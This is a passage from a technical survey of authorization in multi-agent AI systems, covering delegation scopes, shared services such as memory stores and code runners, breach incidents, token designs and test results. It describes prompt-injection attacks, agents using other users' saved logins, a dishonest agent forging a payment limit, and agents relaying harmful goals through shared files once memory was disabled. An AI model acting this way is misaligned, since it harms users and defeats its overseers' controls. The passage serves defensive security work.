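### Bounded Agents

Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, proposes a similar design and measures it. Each party has a scope with four parts: the resources it may use (R), the types of action it may take (A), the classes of data it may handle (D), and the combinations of actions it must not perform in one session (X). When an agent delegates, software outside the model combines the agent's scope with the scope of the recipient's role:

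S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

The recipient keeps only the permissions that appear in both scopes and inherits every prohibition from either. If Orchestrator may handle only team totals, Finance is limited to team totals while it works for Orchestrator, even though it reads individual salaries for the accounts staff. Muruaga proves that the harm a party can do never grows from one delegation to the next, provided whatever earlier parties have used of a common budget also counts against later ones. The limit may stay the same at each step, though, and whether it shrinks depends on how the company sets the scopes.

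The prohibited combinations cover actions that are harmless separately. For example, an agent may read confidential documents or send external email, but not both in the same session. Muruaga shows that if the list of prohibited combinations includes at least one pair of actions required for each forbidden outcome, no sequence of permitted actions can produce any of those outcomes. This result depends heavily on the list being complete. In one benchmark, the full list blocked all 544 attempts to steal data, but after he removed a single pair, 39.9 per cent succeeded.

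In his main test, Muruaga assumed that an attacker already controlled the model, so the results don't depend on how easily a particular model is fooled. He inserted the attacker's call after the agent's first legitimate one in AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. Across 609 combinations of task and attack, protection cut the success rate of attempts to send data or money out from between 75 and 100 per cent, depending on the kind of attack, to zero. The rate fell from 38.6 to 4.0 per cent for destructive attacks, and from 90.5 to 12.1 per cent for attacks that changed records or bookings. Of the 18 attacks that still worked, 14 used the same type of action as the legitimate task, as when an agent allowed to create calendar entries creates a false one.

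The protection reduced the share of tasks agents completed by 13.9 percentage points when the system refused every action that needed approval, and by 8.6 points when a simulated person could approve such actions. Under the stricter setting, the drop was only 4 points in travel but nearly 19 in banking. The checks took under a quarter of a millisecond in 99 per cent of cases on an idle laptop processor, not counting the model or the network. The lists also took little work to write, since the largest set of tools, with 32, needed only seven forbidden pairs and eight longer sequences.

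Muruaga also ran Progent, an existing system for restricting what agents may do, on AgentDojo. Progent blocked data theft as well as his own design did, and agents completed about as many tasks under it in the two domains he compared. The results are therefore good evidence for enforcing rules outside the model, but they don't show that his design is better than others.

They also don't show how much a company gains by blocking calls between agents, because AgentDojo tests a single agent with its tools. Muruaga tested delegation separately, in 99 scenarios of two to eight steps. The system correctly permitted 23 and refused the other 76. He designed the scenarios to check his own rules, so the results show that the system follows those rules, but not how real agents would behave under them.

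The system doesn't block an attack that reads data in one session and sends it in another, because it discards its record of past actions when a session ends. Cloudflare's design carries restrictions over to the new task to prevent this, but nobody has published a test of how well that works.

### What an allowed connection still carries

Default-deny determines whether Orchestrator may call Finance, but not what Finance does once called. In Ma and colleagues' simulation, for example, the finance agent disclosed a supplier's sealed bid over a connection the company wanted. Limiting the requests Finance accepts helps a great deal, but only if the limit is tight. If the rule permits "questions about staffing costs", Finance may well answer one with a list of salaries.

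Default-deny also has no effect on data that moves without one agent calling another, which is why it lowered the number of agents with access to salaries only from six to five. Likewise, if Amazon had removed only the permission to invoke other agents from AgentCore's default role, any agent with that role could still have read the others' memories, used their code interpreters and downloaded their images.

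## Analysing shared services

After the six-agent company restricted calls between agents, five agents could still obtain salaries, two of them without calling another agent. The Coding agent got the salaries through the code runner, and the Research agent found them in the log. The runner and the log are shared services, meaning components that several agents use.

A shared service can connect two parties with different rights even if they never exchange a message. It may have its own permissions, which become available to everyone who can instruct it. It may also keep what one party gives it and pass it on to another.

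Default-deny can block all 380 one-way connections between twenty agents, but if all twenty can write to a shared log and search it, information can still pass between any two of them.

### Six questions for every service

An assessor can find out what a service connects by asking six questions:

1. Under whose identity does it act? If it uses its own account, anyone who can instruct it may obtain whatever that account can reach.
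2. Who can instruct it? This includes people who write the text or code that it processes, as well as those with permission to call it.
3. What does it store? A service may keep temporary files, error messages, old answers and credentials besides its intended contents.
4. Who can read what it stores?
5. Does it check the original requester? Checking only the immediate caller can establish that Orchestrator may use the search, but not that the person behind the request may see the results.
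6. What does it do when that check fails? A check also fails when it gets no answer, for example because the login service is down.

Answers can differ between operations of the same service, so the assessor should ask about each operation separately, including background jobs that run without a request. For the first five questions, the table shows unfavourable answers that an assessor might well find.

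| Service | Acts as | Instructed by | Stores | Readable by | Checks original requester |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code runner | Its own role | Any agent that submits code | Files from earlier jobs | Later jobs | No |
| Search index or log | An account that can read every source | Any agent that can search | Copies of documents and answers | Everyone who can search | No |
| Shared memory or cache | Its own account | Any agent that saves or recalls notes | Notes, old answers, passwords | Any agent with a similar query | Only which company it belongs to |
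| Tool server | Each customer in turn | Any connected agent | Many customers' credentials | Whoever controls the server | Yes, but a bug can mix up customers |
| Login or policy gateway | An account that other services trust | Everyone | Sessions and their permissions | Administrators | Yes, until the check fails |

The assessor can then add the answers to the access graph, with an authority arrow from everyone who can instruct the service and an information arrow to everyone who can read its contents.

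### Code runners with their own role

If a code runner has its own role, every agent that can submit a program to it can use that role, as with the code interpreters in Amazon's AgentCore. When the Coding agent reads salaries through the runner, the payroll log lists the runner as the source of the query, so an assessor has to compare that log with the runner's list of jobs to trace the query to Coding.

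A runner without any role can still leak data through leftover files. If Finance's program leaves a temporary file of salaries and Coding's program runs next in the same folder, Coding can read the file.

The company could give payroll jobs a separate runner that only Finance may use, and remove payroll access from the shared one. It would then have to maintain a second runner that would be idle for most of the month. Alternatively, each job could run with a short-lived credential that allows only what the submitting agent may do. One runner could then serve everyone, but the company would need a system to issue the credentials, and the runner would have to start each job in a clean environment, which takes time.

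The people who build a runner can also determine what it does. Krti Tallam's *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* describes a production platform that ran agents in containers. The platform verified each container's identity but not how it was built, so a container made from an unverified image could present valid credentials. The engineers fixed this by building the containers on base images whose origin the platform could verify. An assessor should therefore ask who can change the code inside a runner, as well as who can send it jobs.

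### Search indexes and logs

A search index holds copies of many documents, arranged so that a program can find passages quickly. The program that builds it has to read every source, so it often runs under an account with broad access. If the index checks only whether an agent may search, every agent with that permission can read everything in it, including documents whose access lists exclude that agent. A log has the same weakness, and its contents are harder to predict because it records whatever the agents write.

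The leak is visible when an agent's answer includes a passage from a document the agent cannot open. The document's access log won't show the leak, because only the indexing program opened the document.

One fix is to store each document's access list with its index entry and leave out results that the reader could not open at the source. The index then has to keep up with changes to those lists. If it copies them once a night, someone who loses access to a document at nine in the morning can still find its contents until the next copy.

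Filtering also makes answers incomplete, and the reader may not realise it. In an example from *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, an analyst asks for a summary of liabilities that could change a valuation, but the agent that retrieves the documents has no access to a restricted memo about one of them. Tallam thinks the analyst may be entitled to a partial summary, but not to one presented as complete. The search could report that it withheld something, but the analyst would then know that a restricted document on the subject exists. Revealing that a payroll file exists does no harm, since everybody knows a company has one, but revealing that there is a memo about a possible lawsuit might.

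Separate logs avoid the need to filter every search. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), guidance from an industry group, requires a service with several customers to partition its audit logs by customer when it collects, stores and searches them. Within one company, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners instead recommend a single log of all exchanges between agents. Such a log is very useful to investigators, but it may also reveal more than any other shared service in the company.

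The company could let every agent write to the unified log but only investigators read it. Research could have a second log that records which agent called which, and when, but not what they said. Research would lose some detail it now uses, and the company would have to decide whether Research needs that detail for its work.

### Shared memory and caches

Agents use a memory store to save notes that may help with later tasks. When an agent starts a task, the store typically returns the notes most similar to the request. Similarity doesn't depend on who owns a note, so a store that serves several people can easily return one person's notes to another.

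*Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues, 2026) tested how well MemClaw, a live memory service, kept agents' memories separate. A customer can divide its agents into groups and mark a memory as visible to one group or one agent. When an agent requested a memory by its identifier, MemClaw correctly established which agent was asking, but the code that fetched the memory ignored this and checked only that the memory belonged to the same customer. An agent restricted to its own group could therefore read another group's memory.

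MemClaw's operator fixed this the day after the main tests. In a new test, the service refused all 36 requests from agents confined to their own group and allowed all 36 requests from agents with permission to read across groups.

Searching, a separate operation, had its own weakness. Margalit and colleagues ran searches with a key valid for the whole customer and a filter for the searching agent's group. In 72 of 164 cases, or 44 per cent, the search returned a memory the agent was not entitled to see. It also failed to find 4 of 28 memories that agents were entitled to see. In another experiment on the same service, however, 80 searches by agents outside a group returned none of its memories, so an assessor who had run only that experiment would have concluded that the filter worked. Three of the five researchers work for the company behind MemClaw, which makes these unflattering results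 more credible.

Background jobs can cross the same boundaries. *Entity-Collision* (2026) describes a clean-up job that compared all memories in a store, across customers, found near-duplicates, and hid whichever one had the lower importance score. A customer who wrote similar notes with higher scores could make another customer's notes disappear without reading them or asking for anything. The fix limited comparisons between agents' memories to those with the same owner, and the job still removed an agent's own duplicates.

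The consequences can be more serious if the notes contain passwords. In *Whose Credential Is It?*, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a store of 763 logins belonging to 99 simulated users of everyday apps such as Gmail and Amazon. They checked which notes the store returned for 414 tasks. For 84.7 per cent of the apps that a task required, the results included another user's login. Across 54 configurations, the figure ranged from 28.9 to 99.6 per cent. Only partitioning the store by user brought it to zero.

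However, agents rarely used these logins. With notes retrieved in the ordinary way, one model acted in another user's account in at most 3 of 60 runs. Misuse was much more common when the memory lacked the user's own login for an app but contained someone else's, worded as if it were the user's. Seven models, several of them current, then used the wrong account in 80 to 94 per cent of runs. When So and colleagues put the user's own login back beside the other one for two of the models, misuse fell from 31 of 35 runs to one run for one model and none for the other.

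Writing the owner's name in each note also reduced misuse, from 92 to 1 of 305 matched runs, although each model completed three to five fewer tasks when the memory was accurate. Writing the wrong name brought much of the misuse back, so the login system has to supply the name rather than the agent guessing it. The paper by So and colleagues treats such labels as a second layer behind access control, which seems right because a label only helps if the model takes it into account.

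A test that checks only whether the agent finished its task may miss this kind of harm or even count it as a success. In 29 runs, the agent passed the benchmark's official check while using another user's account. In one, it bought the right earbuds with somebody else's saved card.

Shared notes can also do damage when they contain no secrets. If one team notes that all figures are in thousands, an agent might misstate another team's budget. *No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of problem unintentional cross-user contamination.

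*A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) reports experiments with synthetic users in which each of three fixes blocked disclosure between users: separate memory stores, a filter by owner, and an ownership check on the results. All three also stop agents from learning from one another's work, which is often the reason for sharing a memory. The company could keep one common store for facts that everyone may know and separate stores for the rest, but passwords should not be kept in either.

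Turning memory off may not be enough. The survey also describes agents that used memory to pass their harmful goals on to later agents. When the researchers disabled the memory, some of the agents used shared files instead.

A cache, which saves a service's answers for reuse, can also reveal protected data to people who aren't allowed to see it. Suppose the head of finance asks for the pay of everyone in a team, and the cache saves the answer under the wording of the question. A manager who asks the same question gets the saved answer, and nothing checks whether the manager is allowed to see it. The cache should store the requester's permissions with the question and reuse an answer only when both match. It will then reuse fewer answers, so the service will be slower and cost more to run.

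### Tool servers that hold many customers' credentials

A tool server connects agents to another system, such as a customer database or a project planner. A tool server used by many companies often keeps a credential for each of them. Anyone who breaks into the server, or benefits from a bug in it, may reach the data of companies that have no connection to one another.

Drift, Salesloft's AI chat agent, had this weakness. Businesses put Drift on their websites to talk to potential customers and connected it to systems such as Salesforce, where they keep customer records. According to notices in Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*, an attacker had access to Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June 2025. The attacker then got into Drift's cloud environment and took the tokens that connected Drift to its customers' systems.

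Google's advisory, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), dates the theft of Salesforce data to 8–18 August 2025. The attacker exported large amounts of data and searched it for passwords and keys to other systems. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens on 20 August. Google later found that the attacker had also read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts, and it advised customers to treat every token stored in Drift as potentially compromised.

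A Google analyst said in CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree* that Google knew of "over 700 potentially impacted organizations". Salesforce spoke of a "small number of customers". The statements don't necessarily conflict, because Google was counting organisations that might have lost data.

The attacker used the tokens directly and didn't have to trick the chat agent, as in the earlier example of a finance agent that leaves its token in a file. Much the same could have happened with a conventional program. The connections seemed to a customer's systems to come from Drift. Customers could recognise them mainly by the address they came from, so Clari/Salesloft told customers to be suspicious of any Drift token used from an address that wasn't Drift's.

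Separate credentials did not contain the theft. Another Google analyst told CyberScoop that a single token stolen from Salesloft gave the attacker access to the tokens of any organisation linked to Drift. In September 2025, CyberScoop noted that Salesloft had not explained why it kept the tokens in that cloud environment. To benefit from separate credentials, a service must also store them so that no single key gives access to them all, which makes the service harder to run. Limits on each credential did help, because the attacker could read only the Google Workspace accounts specifically connected to Drift, not others in the same organisation.

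During the clean-up, Salesloft took Drift offline from 5 to 16 September. Salesforce had also disconnected Salesloft's main product as a precaution, although investigators found no sign of an attack on it beyond limited reconnaissance. Customers who had connected Drift to other systems with their own keys had to revoke those keys themselves, which is difficult without a list of them.

Asana, which makes project-planning software, released an MCP server on 1 May 2025 that let customers' AI tools work with their Asana data. On 4 June the company found a bug that could have shown one organisation's data to users in another. The exposed data may have included discussions and uploaded files, according to TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data*. Asana told customers in a letter that the exposure "was not a result of a hack" (UpGuard, 2025). There was no indication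 that anyone had viewed another organisation's data.

The bug seems to have been there from the start, which means it went unnoticed for 34 days. Each user had logged in properly and every request succeeded, so nobody had a reason to complain. The status page messages collected in IsDown's *Outage in Asana* (2025) referred only to "maintenance" from 5 June until 16 June, when Asana notified customers. A company that relied on the status page would have had no reason to look for a leak during those eleven days. Asana restored the server on 17 June but had customers reconnect to it manually.

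Asana has publicly described the fault only as a bug in its code, so it is hard to say which safeguard would have prevented it. Running a separate server for each customer would probably have been the most reliable, but also the most expensive. A cheaper option is to have the database behind the server check which organisation the user belongs to, so that a mistake in the server alone doesn't expose anything. The Coalition for Secure AI requires such a check at every step and again at the system that holds the data. The check adds some delay and works only if the request still identifies the user when it arrives.

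*AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* (Bhushan, 2026) reports that shared infrastructure was also involved in OpenAI's 2026 evaluation incident.

### Login and policy gateways

A gateway sits in front of other services, verifies who is making each request, and decides what that request is allowed to do. The services behind it often accept its decision without checking it themselves, so one mistake in the gateway can expose all of them.

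The typical mistake is to grant wider access when a check fails. The gateway on Tallam's platform did this when it fell back from a login limited to one workspace to a general login. It could still identify the user, so it let the requests through. The platform also wrongly reported that the workspace limit was in place, so the user believed the workspace was isolated and the audit record showed a restriction that didn't exist.

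No attacker caused either of these faults or the gap in the container checks. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* attributes them to reasonable engineering decisions, such as keeping a service running when part of it fails. In each case, someone could end up with more access than intended without anyone being able to see it. Three faults on one platform don't show how common such problems are, but engineers will often be tempted to make the same choice to keep their service up.

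This kind of fault produces almost no symptoms, but an assessor can look for sessions that have a user and no workspace, or for periods when requests kept succeeding while the login service was down.

The engineers' repair was to refuse such requests, which stops everyone's work whenever the login service is down. If the service is available 99.9 per cent of the time, it is down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. A gateway that falls back to general access instead leaves everyone unconfined for those 43 minutes. An attacker who could overload the login service could choose when the outage began.

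Tallam concedes that some systems can't tolerate a hard stop every time authorization falls short, and calls for a planned way to run them with reduced service. The Coalition for Secure AI is stricter about highly capable agents. It requires gateways to refuse their requests when a check fails, but also wants a safe fallback, such as human approval or halting the agent.

A fallback is safe if it permits nothing that the request could not have done under the normal check:

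*access during the failure* ⊆ *access when the check works*

Letting users read public documents while the login service is down would satisfy this condition, provided that everyone may normally read them. Letting users open every workspace would not, because that would include workspaces they could not otherwise open.

### When services use one another

Shared services also copy data from one another, so a company can fix one and still leak the same data through another. Suppose the company filters log results by reader, so Research can no longer find salaries there. An investigator's agent, which is allowed to see everything in the log, searches it and saves a summary in the common memory. Research then searches the memory for staffing costs and gets the salaries. The log's filter correctly gave the investigator's agent access to the salaries, and the memory's access list allowed Research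 to read the summary.

To prevent this, the company can label anything an agent copies from the log with the log's restrictions, and have the common memory enforce them. This is harder than filtering a single service, because every service has to support the same labels, and the labels have to stay attached when a model rewrites the text. It is simpler to stop the investigator's agent from writing to the common memory. The agent then can't save anything useful to others there, but it probably produces very little that the rest of the company needs.

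Services that call one another tend not to pass on the original requester's identity. If a search service calls a memory service under its own account, the memory service can check only whether the search service may read a note, not whether the original requester may. Bhushan recommends that every authorization log record the person, the agent and the running program separately, rather than merging them into one service account. This would let an investigator work out afterwards who made a request, but the memory service needs the same information when it checks access if it is to refuse the request.

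## Limiting authority as it passes along a chain

Suppose a memory service can trace a request from a manager through a planning agent and a search service. It must still determine what the request may read. This depends on the request's effective authority, which is what it may do after the software applies the limits of every party in the chain.

### Three rules for an intermediary

In the payroll case, the chain consists of the manager, the planning agent and the finance agent. Suppose they have these permissions:

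| Operation | Manager | Planning agent | Finance agent | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the team's budget | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Read individual pay | No | No | Yes | No |
| Read performance reviews | Yes | No | No | No |
| Change the rota | Yes | Yes | No | No |

If the finance agent acts with its own authority, it can read individual pay and pass it back to the manager, which repeats the original leak.

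If the finance agent acts with the manager's authority, it can't read individual pay, but it can now read performance reviews and change the rota, neither of which the company meant it to do. If the agent then reads an invoice containing planted instructions and follows them, it does so with the manager's rights.

If it may do only what every party in the chain may do, it can read the team's budget and nothing else. This rule takes the intersection of the parties' permission sets:

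E = P₁ ∩ P₂ ∩ … ∩ Pₙ

A request passed along a chain has only the authority that every party in the chain holds. Adding a party can reduce that authority or leave it unchanged, but never increase it. Where permissions have limits, the lowest one applies. If a manager may spend €500 and a planning agent €200, the request is limited to €200.

*Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* describes the same choice between giving every agent the person's full authority, which is more than its task needs, and giving it only its own, which may not be enough to finish the task. The paper therefore proposes that the person's permission be necessary but not sufficient for each later step. ServiceNow's role masking follows the intersection rule for two parties, since an agent gets only the listed roles that its invoker also has.

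The rule works only if permissions mean the same thing in every system. If the planning system's "team budget" excludes contractors and the finance system's includes them, the software may treat two different permissions as one. Ibrahim and Li point out that narrowing a permission requires an agreed ordering of permissions from broader to narrower, and that each field of work has to define its own.

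### When the intersection is too small

The manager wants to know what a weekend shift would cost. The answer depends on individual pay, which neither he nor the planning agent is permitted to read, so the intersection rule blocks a request that the company would like to allow. Giving them both access to individual pay would let the request through but remove the protection on that data.

The company can instead permit all three parties to use a narrow operation that returns only the cost of a proposed shift for one existing team. A conventional program with its own access to payroll performs the operation. A developer can read and test a program this small, which isn't possible with a model that answers free-form questions. In the six-agent company, a similar change was the final reduction in the number of agents with access to salaries, from three to one.

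The finance agent can still give individual pay figures to an accounts clerk, because that chain contains only the clerk and the finance agent, and both are allowed to read the figures. Removing the finance agent's access altogether would have prevented this.

However, someone has to write an operation for each legitimate question, and busy developers may be tempted to write a broad one that reintroduces the original leak.

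### The Android precedent

Smartphones had this problem well before AI agents did. Each Android app has its own permissions, and apps can send one another messages. Felt, Wang and colleagues studied what happens when an app with a permission performs a task for an app without it in *Permission Re-Delegation* (2011).

They surveyed 16 preinstalled apps, the 756 most popular free apps and the 100 most popular paid ones. Of these 872 apps, they counted 320 (37 per cent) as at risk because they had sensitive permissions and also accepted background messages from any other app. An at-risk app isn't necessarily vulnerable, so to find actual vulnerabilities they wrote a tool that searched the code of the at-risk preinstalled apps for paths from a public entry point to a protected operation. They then tried the paths out.

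Researchers built working attacks on 15 vulnerabilities in 5 of the 16 preinstalled apps. For example, buttons in the Settings app switched Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and location tracking on or off by sending the app a message, but Settings accepted the same message from any app. An app could also make the phone's clock sound an endless alarm. None of the attacks showed the user which app was responsible. Android's developers confirmed and fixed several of the vulnerabilities, but the tool used to search for them probably missed others because it couldn't follow some kinds of path.

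Felt and colleagues didn't want to rely on app developers to prevent this, because the harm didn't fall on the developers' own apps. They put the defence in the operating system and called it IPC Inspection, after inter-process communication, the technical term for messages between programs. When a requester R sends a message to a deputy D, the system reduces D's permissions:

P(D) becomes P(D) ∩ P(R)

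If D then contacts a third app, that app's permissions shrink in the same way, so the rule covers the whole chain. The phone normally starts a separate copy of D to handle the request, so the copy the user is working with keeps its permissions. In tests, the defence stopped every attack the researchers had built.

IPC Inspection also interfered with some useful apps. Beer Cloud, which helped people find bars that served a particular beer, used another app to scan barcodes. It would have needed its own camera permission, although the scanner already asked the user before taking a picture. Of 20 apps chosen at random, 11 deliberately offered services to other apps or used other apps' services, and might have needed changes. Felt and colleagues suggested having the phone ask the user to grant such permissions temporarily.

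IPC Inspection doesn't reduce an app's permissions when the app receives a reply, an exception that matters more for AI agents than it did for phones. Without it, Beer Cloud would have lost its access to the user's location after receiving a reply from a scanner that had no such access. Felt and colleagues thought attacks through replies would be uncommon. But a language model can treat a reply as an instruction, as happened in Naik and colleagues' experiments when the database agent returned social security numbers along with a request to email them.

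IPC Inspection also doesn't control data that an app obtained earlier for its own purposes. A mapping app could still give a stored location to an app without location access, and a finance agent that has stored last month's accounts could give salaries to a requester without access to them.

### Exchanging tokens

Android can monitor the messages between apps, but agents often run on systems with no shared monitor. Their requests therefore need to carry evidence of who is in the chain, usually in a token listing its subject, permissions and expiry time.

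The main standard for passing authority between services is the Internet Engineering Task Force's *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (2020). Suppose the finance agent receives a request with the manager's token. The agent sends that token to an authorization server and requests a new one to use with payroll. The server can give the new token fewer permissions than the old one and make it valid only for payroll.

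The new token can name only the manager, so that the finance agent effectively impersonates him. Or it can name the manager as the person being acted for, the finance agent as the current actor, and the planning agent as an earlier actor, which gives payroll a record of the whole chain.

However, the standard allows payroll to base access decisions only on the token's main contents and the current actor. Earlier actors in that record are "informational only", so payroll can log the planning agent's involvement but can't refuse the request because of it. A company that wants the intersection rule must therefore have the authorization server apply the planning agent's limits when it issues the token. The standard suggests limiting what tokens permit and how long they last, but it doesn't require each new token to be narrower than the last. It also doesn't require each agent to sign its own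 step, so payroll has to trust the server's record of the chain.

*Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules for preserving and checking the history of a delegation chain. Its six variants differ partly in how much of the chain they disclose, since a company may not want an outside service to learn the name of every internal agent. The proposal is still a draft, so a company can't assume that its suppliers support it.

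### The ban on passing tokens through

An agent could avoid the exchange by forwarding the token it received. The Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to tools, forbids its servers to do this. Its *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires each server to accept only tokens issued for that server and to use a separate token for any service it calls.

The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes several risks of using one token at more than one service. A client that can use its token directly at the next service may escape limits that the server was supposed to impose, such as a cap on the number of requests. At the next service, the request may be logged under the wrong party's name. And if several services accept the same token, an attacker who breaks into one can use the token at the others.

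A server can comply with the ban and still be a confused deputy, because the ban doesn't restrict whose authority the separate token carries. The server could obtain a token for its own account, with access to everything, and use it for every caller. An assessor should therefore check what the separate token permits, as well as whether the server requested one.

A user's consent for one client can also be applied to another. Some servers use a single identity with an outside service, whichever client they are working for. If the outside service has recorded a user's approval of that identity, it may skip the approval screen when a different client requests access. The protocol requires such servers to obtain the user's consent for each client separately.

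### Tokens that can only shrink

Some tokens let any holder add restrictions but not remove them. A well-known design from 2014, called macaroons, does this with a function known as HMAC. The function combines a key with a piece of text to produce a short code, and nobody without the key can feasibly produce the same code. Suppose payroll has a secret key K and issues a token with the identifier *id*. One holder adds restriction c₁, "team totals only", and the next adds c₂, "expires at noon":

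s₀ = HMAC(K, id)
s₁ = HMAC(s₀, c₁)
s₂ = HMAC(s₁, c₂)

Each holder passes on the identifier, the restrictions and only the latest code. The recipient of s₂ can use it as the key to add another restriction. Removing "expires at noon" would require s₁, which the recipient can't work out from s₂. Payroll knows K, so it can recompute the codes and check that the request satisfies every restriction. A holder can do only what all the restrictions permit, and agents can delegate without contacting a central server.

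These checks can be fast. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* reports that a newer design by Prakash, which also records who delegated to whom, took 0.049 milliseconds per check and rejected all 600 attacks in a test.

This kind of token prevents authority from growing but doesn't make it shrink, because a careless agent can pass its token on without adding restrictions. The data's owner also can't control what the holder passes on. *Subjects, Not Authors* (Lee and Lee, 2026) therefore proposes that the owner set a limit on what all later agents can read. Lee and Lee, who work for Korea Trade Network, use the example of a certificate of origin, which records where goods were made. An importer's agent may read public facts and commercial quantities, but any agent it delegates to may read only the public facts. A delegated agent could therefore check the product's customs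 code but not look up the recipient.

In their design, the later agent carries proof of its identity and of who delegated to it, but no rights. A decision service works out the rights from the current agreement each time the agent acts. Lee and Lee set out what a company gains and loses:

| | Token that can only shrink | Decision service with an owner's ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Who limits the next agent | The current holder | The owner, and the holder within the owner's limit |
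| What the owner can withdraw | One branch of the chain | The whole chain |
| If the central service is down | Checks can continue | Every action stops |

Lee and Lee haven't tested the ceiling. Ibrahim and Li, who also compute access at the time of the request, have built a working version. In their example, Bob delegates to an agent for one hour, and the system places the agent's session within the engineering department. The agent can read a folder only if Bob may read it, his delegation is still valid and the session covers the folder's department. When the hour ends, the agent loses access without anyone having to find and cancel a token.

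### An experiment with four parties

In *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* (2026), Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska of the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) tested how well such checks work along a chain. They used invented data to simulate a health insurance claim with four parties: a client that starts the claim, and agents for the patient, the hospital and the insurer. The patient's agent states what the claim may be for, the hospital's agent validates it, and the insurer's agent decides whether to reimburse it.

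The added protection has three layers. The first identifies the current caller and includes signed details about it. The second carries a record of the original authorization, including the maximum amount, the beneficiary, the parties in the chain and an expiry time. An HMAC protects this record. In the third, each agent signs its own request with a private key. The record and the requests also contain single-use numbers, so an attacker can't reuse an old record or request.

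Donno and colleagues then tried 15 kinds of interference:

| What they interfered with | Attempts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Identity of the sender | 1 | Rejected, because the signature didn't match |
| Request text, caller's details or attached record | 3 | Rejected, because the signed summary didn't match |
| Amount, beneficiary, coverage, treatment or permitted action | 5 | Rejected, because the authorization no longer matched the record |
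| An unexpected party or a different destination | 2 | Rejected, because the path was wrong |
| An old request, an old record or an expired record | 3 | Rejected as used or expired |
| Permissions passed from the patient's agent to the hospital's agent | 1 | Accepted |

In the accepted case, they added the right to approve reimbursements to what the patient's agent had delegated. The software checked that the right parties appeared in the right order, but it never compared the permissions at one step with those at the step before. If Sᵢ is what the i-th delegation permits, it should have checked that

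Sᵢ₊₁ ⊆ Sᵢ

Donno and colleagues tested this check separately from the rest of the system. In practice, an outsider couldn't have exploited the gap, because changing the record without the HMAC key would have invalidated it.

An insider could do more. In a separate experiment, the hospital's agent had the keys it would normally hold and was set up to act dishonestly. It changed the maximum amount from EUR 120 to EUR 9,000, recalculated the code that protected the record, and signed a new request in its own name. The request passed every check, including the insurer's.

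The hospital's agent could do this because all the parties shared one HMAC key. Anyone who can check an HMAC can also produce one, so a valid HMAC shows only that some holder of the key wrote the record. Comparing permissions between steps wouldn't have helped, because the hospital's agent could have rewritten the earlier steps too. If the patient's agent had signed the EUR 120 limit with its own private key, the hospital's agent couldn't have changed the limit without invalidating the signature. Macaroons avoid the problem in another way, because their holders never learn the issuer's key.

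Full protection took a median of 5.1 milliseconds of processing and increased the message from 513 to 3,870 bytes. The software accepted all 400 legitimate runs and rejected all 500 repetitions of five of the attacks. The repetitions show that the software behaves consistently, but the result of 14 out of 15 doesn't estimate the share of real attacks it would stop. The chain was fixed in advance and ran on one computer, so the results are little evidence of how the software would work with agents that choose their own partners or with several servers that must agree on which numbers have been used.

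### Text from outside the chain

Even an untampered chain doesn't show who wrote the text that prompted a request. In the ServiceNow case, the user who planted the instructions wasn't in the chain. It consisted of an administrator and two agents running with the administrator's privileges, so the intersection rule would have allowed the restricted ticket to be copied.

Surapani and colleagues recommend consulting both of their graphs, one tracking authority and the other tracking where content came from, whenever an agent uses a tool. The software can then check whether the text that prompted an action is allowed to use the available authority.

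The strictest version would count the author of any text an agent reads as part of the chain. The ServiceNow agents could then have done no more than the ticket's author, who couldn't read the restricted ticket. But an agent that had read a customer's email could then do almost nothing for the employee who asked it to deal with that email. Felt and colleagues rejected a similar rule for replies because it would have stopped ordinary apps from working.

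Newer designs are more selective. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* describes two:

- **PAuth** works out from the user's task which tool calls to expect, and records where the values in each call come from. A payment whose account number came from an email rather than from the user would therefore stand out. In its developers' tests, it completed all the legitimate tasks and raised a warning for all the planted attacks.
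- **PCAS** records which messages and tool results led to each action, and a program outside the model checks this history against the company's rules. It raised compliance with those rules from 48 to 93 per cent across several leading models.

Both depend on someone stating the task or the rules precisely enough. A vague request such as "deal with my inbox" gives them much less to check against.

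Human approval has a similar weakness, because an authorised person may approve text that an agent wrote. Lee and Lee tested 90 small edits to the rules of a data-sharing agreement, checking each against 344,512 possible requests. Six edits changed only a field's sensitivity label, for example by relabelling the recipient of the goods as a public fact. All six changed what agents could obtain without altering the wording of the policy, and an automatic check for risky policy changes passed them. Lee and Lee propose sending every label change to human review, although they didn't measure how often a reviewer would notice the problem.

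### What one agent tells another

A token limits what a sub-agent can fetch but not what its parent tells it. Under Lee and Lee's ceiling, the decision service would refuse to give a sub-agent the declared value of a shipment. The parent is allowed to read that value, though, and can include it in the sub-agent's instructions. Lee and Lee acknowledge that their ceiling doesn't confine data.

One proposal is a gateway that would check each message between agents against what the recipient is allowed to know. Nobody seems to have built one. An existing system, AgenticRei, intercepts outgoing messages, but it checks whether the sender is allowed to send them, not whether the recipient is allowed to have their contents. The gateway would also have to recognise protected data, such as a salary, after a model has paraphrased it.

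Keeping the data from the parent is more reliable, and Lee and Lee do have evidence for this. They put software between a model and a tool that returned trade certificates, and the software masked company names before the results reached the model. Protected names reached the model in all 105 test cases without masking, even though its instructions required it to anonymise them, and in none with masking. They then tested nine model configurations, and masking again kept the names out of all 439 trials. The models completed 219 of 220 ordinary tasks both with and without masking.

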